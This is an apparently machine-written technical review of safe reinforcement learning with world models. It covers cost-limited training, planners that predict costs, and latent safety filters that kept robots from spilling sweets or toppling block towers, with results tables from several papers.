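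$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big).$$

$J^R$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$, $J^C$ is its average cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of cost. In the simplest version, training adjusts the price after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J^C - b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

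Suppose a shortcut earns 3 more points of reward than a careful route but knocks into vases 12 times per episode, while the careful route touches none. The limit is 2 collisions per episode, $\eta$ is 0.01, and each batch has 20 episodes. The shortcut scores higher as long as $12\lambda < 3$, or $\lambda < 0.25$. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero, rises by 0.1 per batch, and reaches 0.3 after three batches. By then the agent has hit vases 720 times. It switches to the careful route, collisions drop to zero, and the penalty falls by 0.02 per batch. After three more batches the penalty is 0.24, and the shortcut scores higher again.

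Real learners show the same kind of cycle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the multiplier responds late, making the penalty first too small and then far too large, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims to damp these swings by treating the update as a feedback controller, like a thermostat.

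The example also overstates how well the learner would do, because its agent changes route as soon as the penalty makes this worthwhile. A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, and without a model it can learn that an action is harmful only by taking it. A large fixed penalty does not necessarily help either. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ordinary learner with a strong penalty was still less safe than one with a safety filter built from a learned model, because frequent rewards outweighed the occasional bad outcomes.

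A cost limit also suits repeatable harms better than irreversible ones. It applies to an average, so a limit of 0.1 broken vases per episode permits one broken vase in every ten episodes. In Safety-Gymnasium the robot bumps a vase and carries on, so researchers can let this happen thousands of times. An heirloom can't be replaced, so the first accident is the one that matters, and the number of violations during training is more informative than the cost at the end of training.

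### Predicting the cost first

SafeDreamer, the system built by Huang and colleagues, has a world model that predicts a reward and a cost for each latent state in a rollout. One version plans at every step:

1. It generates about 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and runs them through the model.
2. It adds up each rollout's predicted cost and scales the sum to the length of a whole episode.
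3. It keeps the sequences whose scaled cost is below the limit and ranks them by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all of them by lowest cost instead.
4. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats the process for six rounds in all, carries out the first action and starts again.

With a limit of 2 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan passes only if its predicted cost is below about 0.03, so a single confidently predicted collision rules it out. Huang and colleagues kept the limit above zero for camera-image tasks because, with a limit of zero, small errors in the predicted cost could rule out every plan, including standing still.

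Another version trains a policy on imagined rollouts, and the policy then acts without planning. The planning version earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, possibly because it could predict their movement as it acted. The trained policy did better at pushing a box, where the best technique was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which the planner had trouble finding in 15 steps. Across five tasks with camera images, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier system with a world model and a cost signal, and incurred 94.3% less cost.

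Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator as its model. Its predictions were exact and it knew the costs, but it still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles. They attribute this to its limited look-ahead, since it had no estimate of costs beyond its last predicted step. (It also considered only 150 sequences at a time, because running the simulator is slow.)

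### States from which failure is unavoidable

The longer a safety violation can be inevitable before it happens, the further ahead an agent must look. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if nothing has gone wrong yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. One example is a state in which a vase is tipping over out of a robot's reach.

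Their example is a car approaching a stationary pedestrian. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop, so a collision is unavoidable once the pedestrian is less than 40 metres away. Suppose also that the car's model predicts 20 steps ahead, at ten steps per second. When the pedestrian is 41 metres away, the model predicts that the car can cover 40 metres at full speed without a collision, so the car drives on. One step later, the pedestrian is 39 metres away and the model predicts a collision, but it is too late to brake. Predicting 40 steps ahead would have been enough, because that covers the 4 seconds the car needs to stop.

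Thomas and colleagues assume that some number of steps $H^*$ is always enough, meaning that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within $H^*$ steps. They then work out how large the penalty must be. In their training set-up, an agent that commits a violation stays in the unsafe state and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. The most tempting unsafe action earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before that happens. The least rewarding safe behaviour earns the minimum, $r_{\min}$, for ever. The safe choice is always better if

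$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $C$ must exceed 0.11 for $H^* = 10$, 1.73 for $H^* = 100$ and 151 for $H^* = 500$. Harm that takes longer to appear needs a larger penalty, because discounting shrinks it and the agent collects reward in the meantime.

An engineer has to list the states that count as violations, such as a collision, but not the irrecoverable states that lead to them, because the model can learn to find those from experience. This division of labour is close to the one between recognising a violation and predicting it.

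The formula assumes perfect knowledge of how the world works. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If an action scores at least as well as the least rewarding safe behaviour, the agent's choice is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action qualifies. In the experiments, they averaged over several learned models because taking the worst case had been too cautious and had hampered exploration. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the agents they tested.

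Those agents controlled four simulated bodies that had to move forward safely. The cheetah-like one had to keep its head off the ground, and the other three had to avoid falling over. The model's rollouts were 10 steps long. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not contain a hidden safety signal. Their method earned similar or higher reward than four methods that learned without a world model, and it committed far fewer violations.

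### Results on the same tasks

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports the broadest recent comparison, with several kinds of agent trained for five million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The paper's own system, SPOWL, combines a policy trained with a cost signal and a planner that looks three steps ahead. SPOWL follows the plan only if the plan's estimated long-run reward is at least as high as the policy's and its estimated cost is no higher. The table shows one task, in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals. The last column multiplies the average cost per training step by five million.

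| Method | World model | Cost signal | Reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | Yes | Yes | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | Yes | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | No | Yes | 8.5 | 13.5 | 111,000 |
| CPO, limit 25 | No | Yes | 19.2 | 31.0 | 137,500 |
| CVPO, limit 25 | No | Yes | 15.3 | 22.9 | 148,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | No | Yes | 14.5 | 19.7 | 180,500 |
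| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |

On this task, the two systems with both a world model and a cost signal had the fewest accidents in training. SPOWL incurred a little over a third as much cost as PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25, and earned almost twice the reward. Even so, a cost of 66,500 is very high if each unit stands for something fragile. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that early training remains a problem. The model has to learn from violations what costs look like, which can be slow. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after 30,000 steps of random movement in a simulated maze, its cost model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and that it needed about 500,000 training steps to become competent.

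A low total cost can be misleading, because an agent that never learns to get anywhere runs into fewer things. In a task with a four-legged robot, CPO incurred less cost in training than SPOWL but earned no reward.

The ranking of the methods also calls for some caution. The cost limits differ, and a method with a limit of 25 per episode isn't optimized to reduce its cost to 1.5. Methods without a world model tend to need more data, so they might have caught up if training had continued past five million steps. SafeDreamer did much worse here than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where, on the same task, it earned as much reward as a system without a cost signal and had nearly zero cost. Those experiments used camera images, while Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent numerical sensor readings.

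A test within SPOWL comes closer to isolating foresight, because it changes only how actions are chosen and keeps the same model and cost signal. Latyshev and colleagues compared the full system with versions that always used the plan or always used the learned policy. Planning kept costs down when the robot had to push a box, apparently because the rollouts included the trouble a badly placed box would cause. The policy learned faster with the four-legged robot, whose body is hard to model. In the task from the table, planning learned about costs more slowly because unsafe moments were rare in the data. Foresight therefore seems to help most when an action changes where other objects end up, as it does at the shelf.

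### Taking the cost away

TD-MPC2, which never received the cost signal, had the highest reward in all seven tasks. It also had the highest final cost and the highest total cost during training, above every method without a world model. SPOWL's world model builds on TD-MPC2's, so the two are reasonably comparable. Huang and colleagues provide similar pairs, since SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, which learns from imagined rollouts and reward alone.

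| Task | Source of cost | With cost signal: reward / cost | Without: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing (SafeDreamer, DreamerV3) | Skidding wheels | 763.1 / 0.04 | 775.1 / 580.1 |
| Formula One track (SafeDreamer, DreamerV3) | Barriers and fences | 25.3 / 0.43 | 32.2 / 56.36 |
| Pushing a box (SPOWL, TD-MPC2) | Obstacles and risky areas | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Pressing buttons (SPOWL, TD-MPC2) | Obstacles, some moving | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 |

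The car-racing result is the most informative because it shows that an agent can avoid nearly all the skidding and lose less than 2% of the reward. DreamerV3's training objective did not reward avoiding skids. When safety conflicts more strongly with the task, as with the buttons, an agent trained with the cost signal also loses much of its reward.

These pairs don't show whether the agents without a cost signal could have predicted the harm. Training SafeDreamer to predict costs also shapes its latent state, so removing the signal may remove information about hazards as well as the reason to avoid them. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct its camera images, the agent's cost did not fall even though it still received the cost signal, which suggests that the latent state matters.

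Thomas and colleagues ran a comparison with less of this problem. They kept the same kind of model and set the penalty $C$ to zero. The agent learned its task about as quickly but had more violations. Even this agent had some reason to stay upright, though, because a fall ended the episode and stopped it from earning more reward. It would have had no such reason to avoid breaking a vase, since that wouldn't end the episode.

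### Changing the hazard after training

If an agent uses its model to choose actions, changing what counts as bad should affect its behaviour everywhere at once, whereas an agent that has only learned to avoid certain actions would have to relearn which ones to avoid in each place.

Researchers have tested this mostly with rewards. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a test in which an agent first learns that one target is worth more than another. The rewards then change so that the second target is worth more, but the agent sees only the area around the first. To pass, it has to head for the second target from places it hasn't revisited since the change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3, adapted when its memory discarded old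 records of an area as new ones came in. Otherwise, the model can keep learning from outdated records that the first target is better.

For a hazard, the equivalent would be an agent that, after one or two accidents with a new kind of object, avoids it from every direction. This would be much closer to how people learn, but the agent would still need those accidents and a signal that they were bad.

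*AnySafe* (2025) lets a person change the hazard while the system is running, without an accident having to happen first. The person must supply an image of the outcome to avoid, and a safety filter that operates on the world model's latent states adapts to it. The same predictions can therefore be used with different definitions of failure. The method assumes that the image appeared in the world model's training data, so it is unclear how the filter would handle kinds of damage absent from that data.

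### Exploring within the limit

Some recent systems aim to avoid exceeding the cost limit at any point in training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on, which it gets from a simulator or from existing recordings. Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

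where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $d$ is the budget, and $Q$ is a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking this action and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the check fails, the cautious policy takes over. The prediction is pessimistic because the agent trains several models and adds a charge wherever they disagree.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6, ignoring the discount. A familiar manoeuvre has a predicted cost of 2, plus 1 for uncertainty, which would bring the total used to 9, so the agent goes ahead. An unfamiliar manoeuvre with the same predicted cost adds 3 for uncertainty, which would bring the total to 11, so the agent falls back. As the agent collects data, the models agree more often, and it can try more manoeuvres.

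Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy satisfies the cost limit, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the models' uncertainty is realistic. In five simulated tasks where the robot's dynamics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on, their method stayed within the limit throughout, but not all of the comparison methods did. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to get past three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, their method earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit. The guarantee covers expected total cost. For irreversible losses, one would want a guarantee that the agent avoids particular states, which Wendl and colleagues leave for later work.

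This approach relies heavily on the cautious policy, which contains knowledge of what is dangerous before the agent takes its first step. It doesn't strictly need a world model. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits expected cost during training with a learned cost estimate and no world model, and the strength of its bound depends on how accurate that estimate already is.

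Another option is to keep the agent out of the real world until it has finished learning. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained entirely inside a learned simulator, guided by people's preferences, and took no unsafe steps in the real environment during training. A learner without a model took roughly 50,000 steps on the grass in a driving task. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because that learner was trained to maximise its return, not to stay off the grass. The figure of zero also covers only the agents' own training, not the collection of the experience from which the simulator learned.

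### Plans that look better than they are

A planner that uses a learned model compares many predicted futures and picks the best, which favours plans that the model has overrated. Wang and colleagues list this among the ways prediction errors lead to unsafe actions. Learned penalty avoidance largely lacks this weakness.

Suppose every way of pulling the book out sideways has a 30% chance of breaking the vase. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A planner that considers one pull will typically estimate a risk between 20% and 40%. If it considers 500 slightly different pulls with independent errors, the lowest estimate will be about three standard deviations too low, which is close to zero. The planner picks that pull because its predicted risk is lowest, but the real risk is still 30%. Considering more pulls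 tends to push the lowest estimate even further below the real risk.

Errors are also largest where the model has little data. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) describe a model trained on data from an agent that almost never enters a certain region. Mistakes about that region barely affect the model's average error, so training doesn't correct them. In their example, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a state where the true reward is negative, so the best plan according to the model goes straight there. If a model is trained on recordings of a careful agent, the rarely visited region is likely to include the accidents. *When World Models Lie* (2026) found that the same kind of error can shift the boundary between safe and unsafe states that a safety filter relies on.

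The size of the effect in practice is less clear. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners' predicted and actual returns on a Safety-Gymnasium goal task. Every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. But the way the system estimates long-term value was expected to produce some overestimation, and a planner that added a more aggressive search method to sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

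The usual defence is some form of pessimism, such as Wendl and colleagues' penalty for uncertainty. The degree of pessimism matters. When Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL on the lowest of several cost estimates, it had dangerous violations. With the highest, it performed worse at its task, so they used the average. Delgrange and colleagues instead limit how fast behaviour can change. Their rule lets the probability of any action at most double in one update, so an agent that pulls sideways 1% of the time can do so at most 2% of the time before it collects new data.

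Staying close to familiar behaviour also has a drawback. *SAFER* (2026), a study of simulated driving, points out that a planner confined to what its model knows can hardly improve on the recorded driving, and that extending the model requires experience of failure. The study gets this experience from other drivers. Half-trained agents and scripted disturbances cause failures in a simulator, an expert labels every state, and the model learns from the labelled data. The trained model predicted recorded collisions before they happened and raised no false alarms on collision-free driving.

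## Robot experiments on preventing spills and collapses

A driving simulator can produce thousands of crashes for a model to learn from, but a person has to clean up each time a real robot spills something or knocks it over. Researchers have therefore tried to learn as much as possible from a small number of recorded failures. Their main tool is the latent safety filter, which judges actions by the latent states a world model predicts. Such filters have kept real robots from spilling sweets and collapsing Jenga towers. Most depend on failure labels, although one experiment tested a filter that had learned only from successes.

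### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura and colleagues designed their filter for failures such as spills. It takes four steps to build and use:

1. The researchers train a world model on recorded behaviour, including careful demonstrations, random movements and failures.
2. People label the recorded images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. From these labels, a classifier learns to give each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
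3. A learning algorithm tries out actions in the world model's rollouts to find the states from which failure is already unavoidable. It produces a safety value $V(z)$ for every latent state, and a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.
4. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that the next action would produce. If the value of that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

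The safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. In words, a situation is only as safe as the worse of two things: how it looks now, and the best future the robot can still reach from it.

Suppose a robot is pulling a book from a stack with a vase on top, and the classifier scores the scene at 0.8. Letting go of the book would lead to a state with a value of 0.6, and pulling harder to one with a value of −0.7. The value of the present state is min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, so the robot can still avoid failure. A moment later, the vase has tipped past its balance point. It's still whole, so the classifier scores the scene at 0.5, but the best available action now leads to a state with a value of −0.8. The value of the present state drops to min(0.5, −0.8) = −0.8, which means the robot can no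 longer save the vase.

Taking the minimum also means that nothing later can make up for a failure. Unlike a limit on average cost, this equation treats every failure as permanent, and the filter doesn't learn which ones really are. It would treat a toppled wooden block and a shattered heirloom alike if both had the same label.

When the robot acts, the filter uses the model to predict only one step ahead. To avoid bad outcomes after that, it relies on the value learned from rollouts.

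### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fall until step 28, when they were down.

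The researchers compared the filter with one that used the same world model and failure classifier but estimated the risk of a violation instead. Each method had 50 attempts.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, looser limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, stricter limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

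Even the robot without a filter had learned from a tuned penalty for knocking over the red blocks. Adding the latent safety filter cut the number of topplings from 18 to 10. The improvement is useful but, with 50 attempts, fairly uncertain.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, plus 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one, and labelled the visible spills by hand. They also trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4 runs, and in 3 of those only a single Skittle fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a better policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

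The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. In one case it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers suspect that the vision system recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model had not learned how they move. They acknowledge that a filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

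### Safe predictions outside the data

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, shows that a world model can miss a failure that is absent from its training data. In a toy example, a simulated car had to avoid two areas, but the training data contained no recordings of it entering one of them. When the researchers ran the world model on actions that would take the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere.

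A model can produce such a jump because it has learned to generate latent states like those in its data. If most of those states are safe, the model will tend to predict a safe state even after an unfamiliar action. The safety equation makes this worse because, like a planner, it favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too good, so the fallback policy may choose a dangerous action that the model predicts is safe.

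When people judge whether a tower will fall, their predictions are noisy and they tend to overpredict collapse. A world model that lacks data on collapses may instead make a single confident prediction that the tower will stand.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a toy car's model on recordings that contained no right turns. The resulting filter rated a situation as unsafe whenever only a right turn would avoid a collision. The direction of the error therefore depends partly on whether the missing data would have shown a danger or a way to avoid one.

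### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues added a measure of the world model's uncertainty. For the block and Jenga experiments, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a central estimate and a spread. The uncertainty of taking action $a$ in state $z$ is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\log \int f(x)^2\,dx,$$

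where $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. The first term measures the spread of all the predictions combined, and the second subtracts the spread that each network already expects. What remains is their disagreement.

For example, suppose two networks predict where a block will slide, and their central estimates are 4 millimetres apart. If each gives a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, $u$ is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally spread predictions. If each gives a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, $u$ is about 0.02. In the second case, the networks agree that the slide is hard to predict, which is different from not having learned how the block slides.

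The filter also needs a threshold $\epsilon$ above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. For Jenga, the researchers set aside 30 recordings. For each recording, they found the level that 90% of the steps stayed below, then used the 28th lowest of these 30 levels as the threshold. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar behaviour.

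The new safety score is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant. A state now counts as a failure if the classifier marks it as one or if the prediction is too uncertain.

Seo and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting arrangements.

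| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Basic filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |
| Same, without separating chance from missing knowledge | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |

The last version had the lowest failure rate, but it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished and succeeded less often than a robot with no filter. That seems a poor trade for a stack of wooden blocks, but the extra caution could be worthwhile if the stack had an heirloom on top.

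Some tasks may go unfinished because these filters switch abruptly between the robot's own action and the fallback. Nakamura (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, reports that a filter that adjusts actions smoothly had twice the task completion rate of earlier switching filters.

In Seo and colleagues' Jenga experiments, a real robot arm with two cameras had to pull a particular block from a tower and put it on top. The researchers collected 720 recordings, of which 480 were successes, 90 were failures and 150 were random movements that never touched the tower. When a person controlled the arm, the uncertainty-aware filter allowed the careful tilting and pulling that the task required but intervened when the person made erratic movements.

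The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower collapsed 82% of the time with the basic filter and 8% of the time with the uncertainty-aware filter, even though they had raised the basic filter's safety margin to make the comparison fairer. This is the strongest evidence here that a learned model can help prevent a real collapse. However, the replayed actions didn't respond to what was happening, and the reported measures don't include how often the robot still got the block out. All the towers had the same basic arrangement. The filter can't reliably protect a tower arranged differently, although it can recognise such a tower as unfamiliar. In a further version, the robot stops and waits for help if even the fallback action has an uncertain outcome.

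### Learning only from successes

The filter trained only on successes comes closest to avoiding damage without failure labels. It learned its world model and safety values from 1,500 successful recordings, so it had no examples of a block falling. It treated anything sufficiently unlike those recordings as a failure. Seo and colleagues also tested it with a second policy, trained to imitate safe demonstrations, and on a harder version of the task in which the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The table gives the share of attempts that failed.

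| Policy and blocks | No filter | Basic filter | Successes only | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, normal blocks | 41% | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| Imitation policy, normal blocks | 44% | 51% | 38% | 15% |
| Original policy, harder blocks | 52% | 49% | 46% | 22% |
| Imitation policy, harder blocks | 58% | 62% | 53% | 31% |

Training on successes alone lowered the failure rate in all four settings, but by only five or six percentage points in three of them. It still did better than the basic filter, which had failure labels but no measure of uncertainty. With the imitation policy, the basic filter did worse than no filter, perhaps because its fallback sometimes chose actions that only looked safe.

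Seo and colleagues conclude that training a filter only on successes and having it flag unfamiliar situations isn't enough for complex tasks. One likely reason is that a collapse begins much like a success, with the middle block sliding and the top one shifting a little. By the time the scene looks unlike any successful attempt, it may be too late to keep the top block from falling. With the original policy and normal blocks, this filter overrode only about a third as many steps as the uncertainty-aware one, which suggests that it failed to intervene when needed more often than it intervened needlessly. It also had no recorded falls to show how a small shift turns into a collapse. But it was trained on half as many recordings as the other filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing failures.

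The method worked better for a toy car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The researchers trained the method on 1,000 recordings made by a driver that knew exactly where a collision became unavoidable and always turned away in time. With no collisions in the data, the uncertainty-aware filter's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe situations, was 84%. The basic filter scored 50%, no better than guessing. Adding ten random recordings, which made collisions about 0.4% of the data, raised the uncertainty-aware filter's score to 93% and the basic filter's to 79%.

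This car was an unusually favourable case because the driver's recordings stopped almost exactly where the danger began. Even so, the researchers had to specify that the area beyond the edge of the map was safe, though unfamiliar, and turn off the uncertainty penalty there to keep the filter from becoming too cautious.

A household robot would face the same problem with a new tablecloth or an unusual mug. It could also make the opposite mistake if its successful recordings included damage that nobody noticed, such as scratches on a shelf, because that damage would look familiar. Choosing which recordings count as successes helps determine what the system avoids, even if nobody labels a failure.

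### Models that are confidently wrong

Measuring disagreement between networks doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal put a toy car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions stayed similar, so the measured uncertainty barely changed before the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent predictions have been wrong by a distance of up to $q$, the filter considers every latent state within $q$ of the next prediction $\hat z$ and uses the worst value:

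$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z).$$

The filter is more cautious when the errors are larger. It starts out cautious because it has no errors to measure yet.

In one of their simulated tasks, which closely resembles the shelf example, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers used 3,000 recordings, including 1,286 failures. In one run, the basic filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, while the new filter moved the arm away earlier. The new filter also had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its camera images, the filter by Seo and colleagues failed less often than the new one, but it treated so many situations as unfamiliar that the robot frequently stalled.

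In 480 runs, a real robot had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. However, the new filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. That might be too late for a fragile object, because the first surprising image could show it already falling.

### Letting the user choose the hazard

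All these filters have a fixed idea of failure, so a new hazard usually means new labels and more training. *AnySafe* instead encodes the user's image of the hazard as a latent state $z_c$ and treats the current state $z$ as a failure if

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(g(z),\, g(z_c)\big) \ge \tau,$$

where $g$ is an extra network, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar its two outputs are, and $\tau$ is a threshold. During training, any recorded image can play the part of the hazard, so the filter learns to avoid many different outcomes.

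The researchers tested the filter on a robot that swept chocolates across a table. The user's image showed the chocolates in a forbidden place. Across 30 replayed sequences with different hazards, the chocolates were too close to that place less than 2% of the time. The filter also recognised a forbidden area between two earlier ones, which three separate filters with fixed hazards all missed.

*AnySafe* needs labelled data as well as the user's image. Similarity between the world model's own latent states was a poor guide to what people would consider the same failure. In a toy car test, using it lowered the filter's balanced accuracy from 94% to 76%. For the sweeping robot, the researchers therefore trained $g$ on 300 recordings labelled with the positions of the chocolates and set the threshold using another 4,000 labelled images. A similarity measure based on position wouldn't be enough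 for a vase, because a broken vase and an intact one can be in the same place. Someone would have to provide labels that distinguish them.

It is easier to describe what a robot should avoid in words than to provide an image. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter to follow instructions such as avoiding a milk box or a wine bottle. The filter learned by trial and error in a simulator rather than from a world model's rollouts. When a robot arm moved a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% of episodes to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%.

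The instruction did affect the filter's behavior. In a separate test, the arm touched the named object in 26% of episodes and an unmentioned one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made much less difference. Besides the instructions, training required the exact distance to each named object, which the simulator supplied. Tabbara and colleagues note that the filter handles only the kinds of rule they trained it on, such as avoiding an object or picking up the right block.

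### Language models as judges of predicted outcomes

A vision-language model might already be able to identify crushed crisps or a slippery cup as bad, but predicting what a particular arm movement will do is harder. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a world model to predict outcomes and a vision-language model to evaluate them. A robot policy proposes many movements, which the system reduces to six distinct plans. The world model predicts the latent states that each plan would lead to, and the vision-language model converts these states into descriptions of the outcomes, such as the robot gripping the cup by its handle. The vision-language model then uses the descriptions to select the plan that best suits the user's instruction.

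The researchers tested this by having a real robot pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps or put a fork in a bowl. They also changed the instructions without retraining anything. For the cup, they mentioned that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to grip the rim. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
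|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| World model with language model | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| World model with success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Language model without world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The success classifier used the same kind of predictions and did as well as the language model until the instructions changed. It had learned a fixed definition of success, while the language model could apply the same predictions to a new concern. In the cup and bag tasks, the language model described 82% of outcomes correctly with the world model, but only 37% without it.

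This system still needs a good deal of information. Wu and colleagues trained the world model on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they wrote descriptions of the recorded outcomes by hand. The original instruction for the bag also said to avoid crushing its contents, and the new one for the cup mentioned the oil. The language model had to use general knowledge to work out that an oily handle is a bad place to grip, but none of these tests showed whether the system would protect something the instruction left out, such as a vase beside the cup. Choosing a plan also took 3.7 seconds, which is fine before a movement starts but far too slow to stop an object that is already tipping.

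Language models can miss damage even after it has happened. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven vision-language models 250 images from simulated robot tasks in which the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, and 250 in which it hadn't. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the harmless images but detected only 56.4% of the failures. Four models detected fewer than 2%. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the harmless images.

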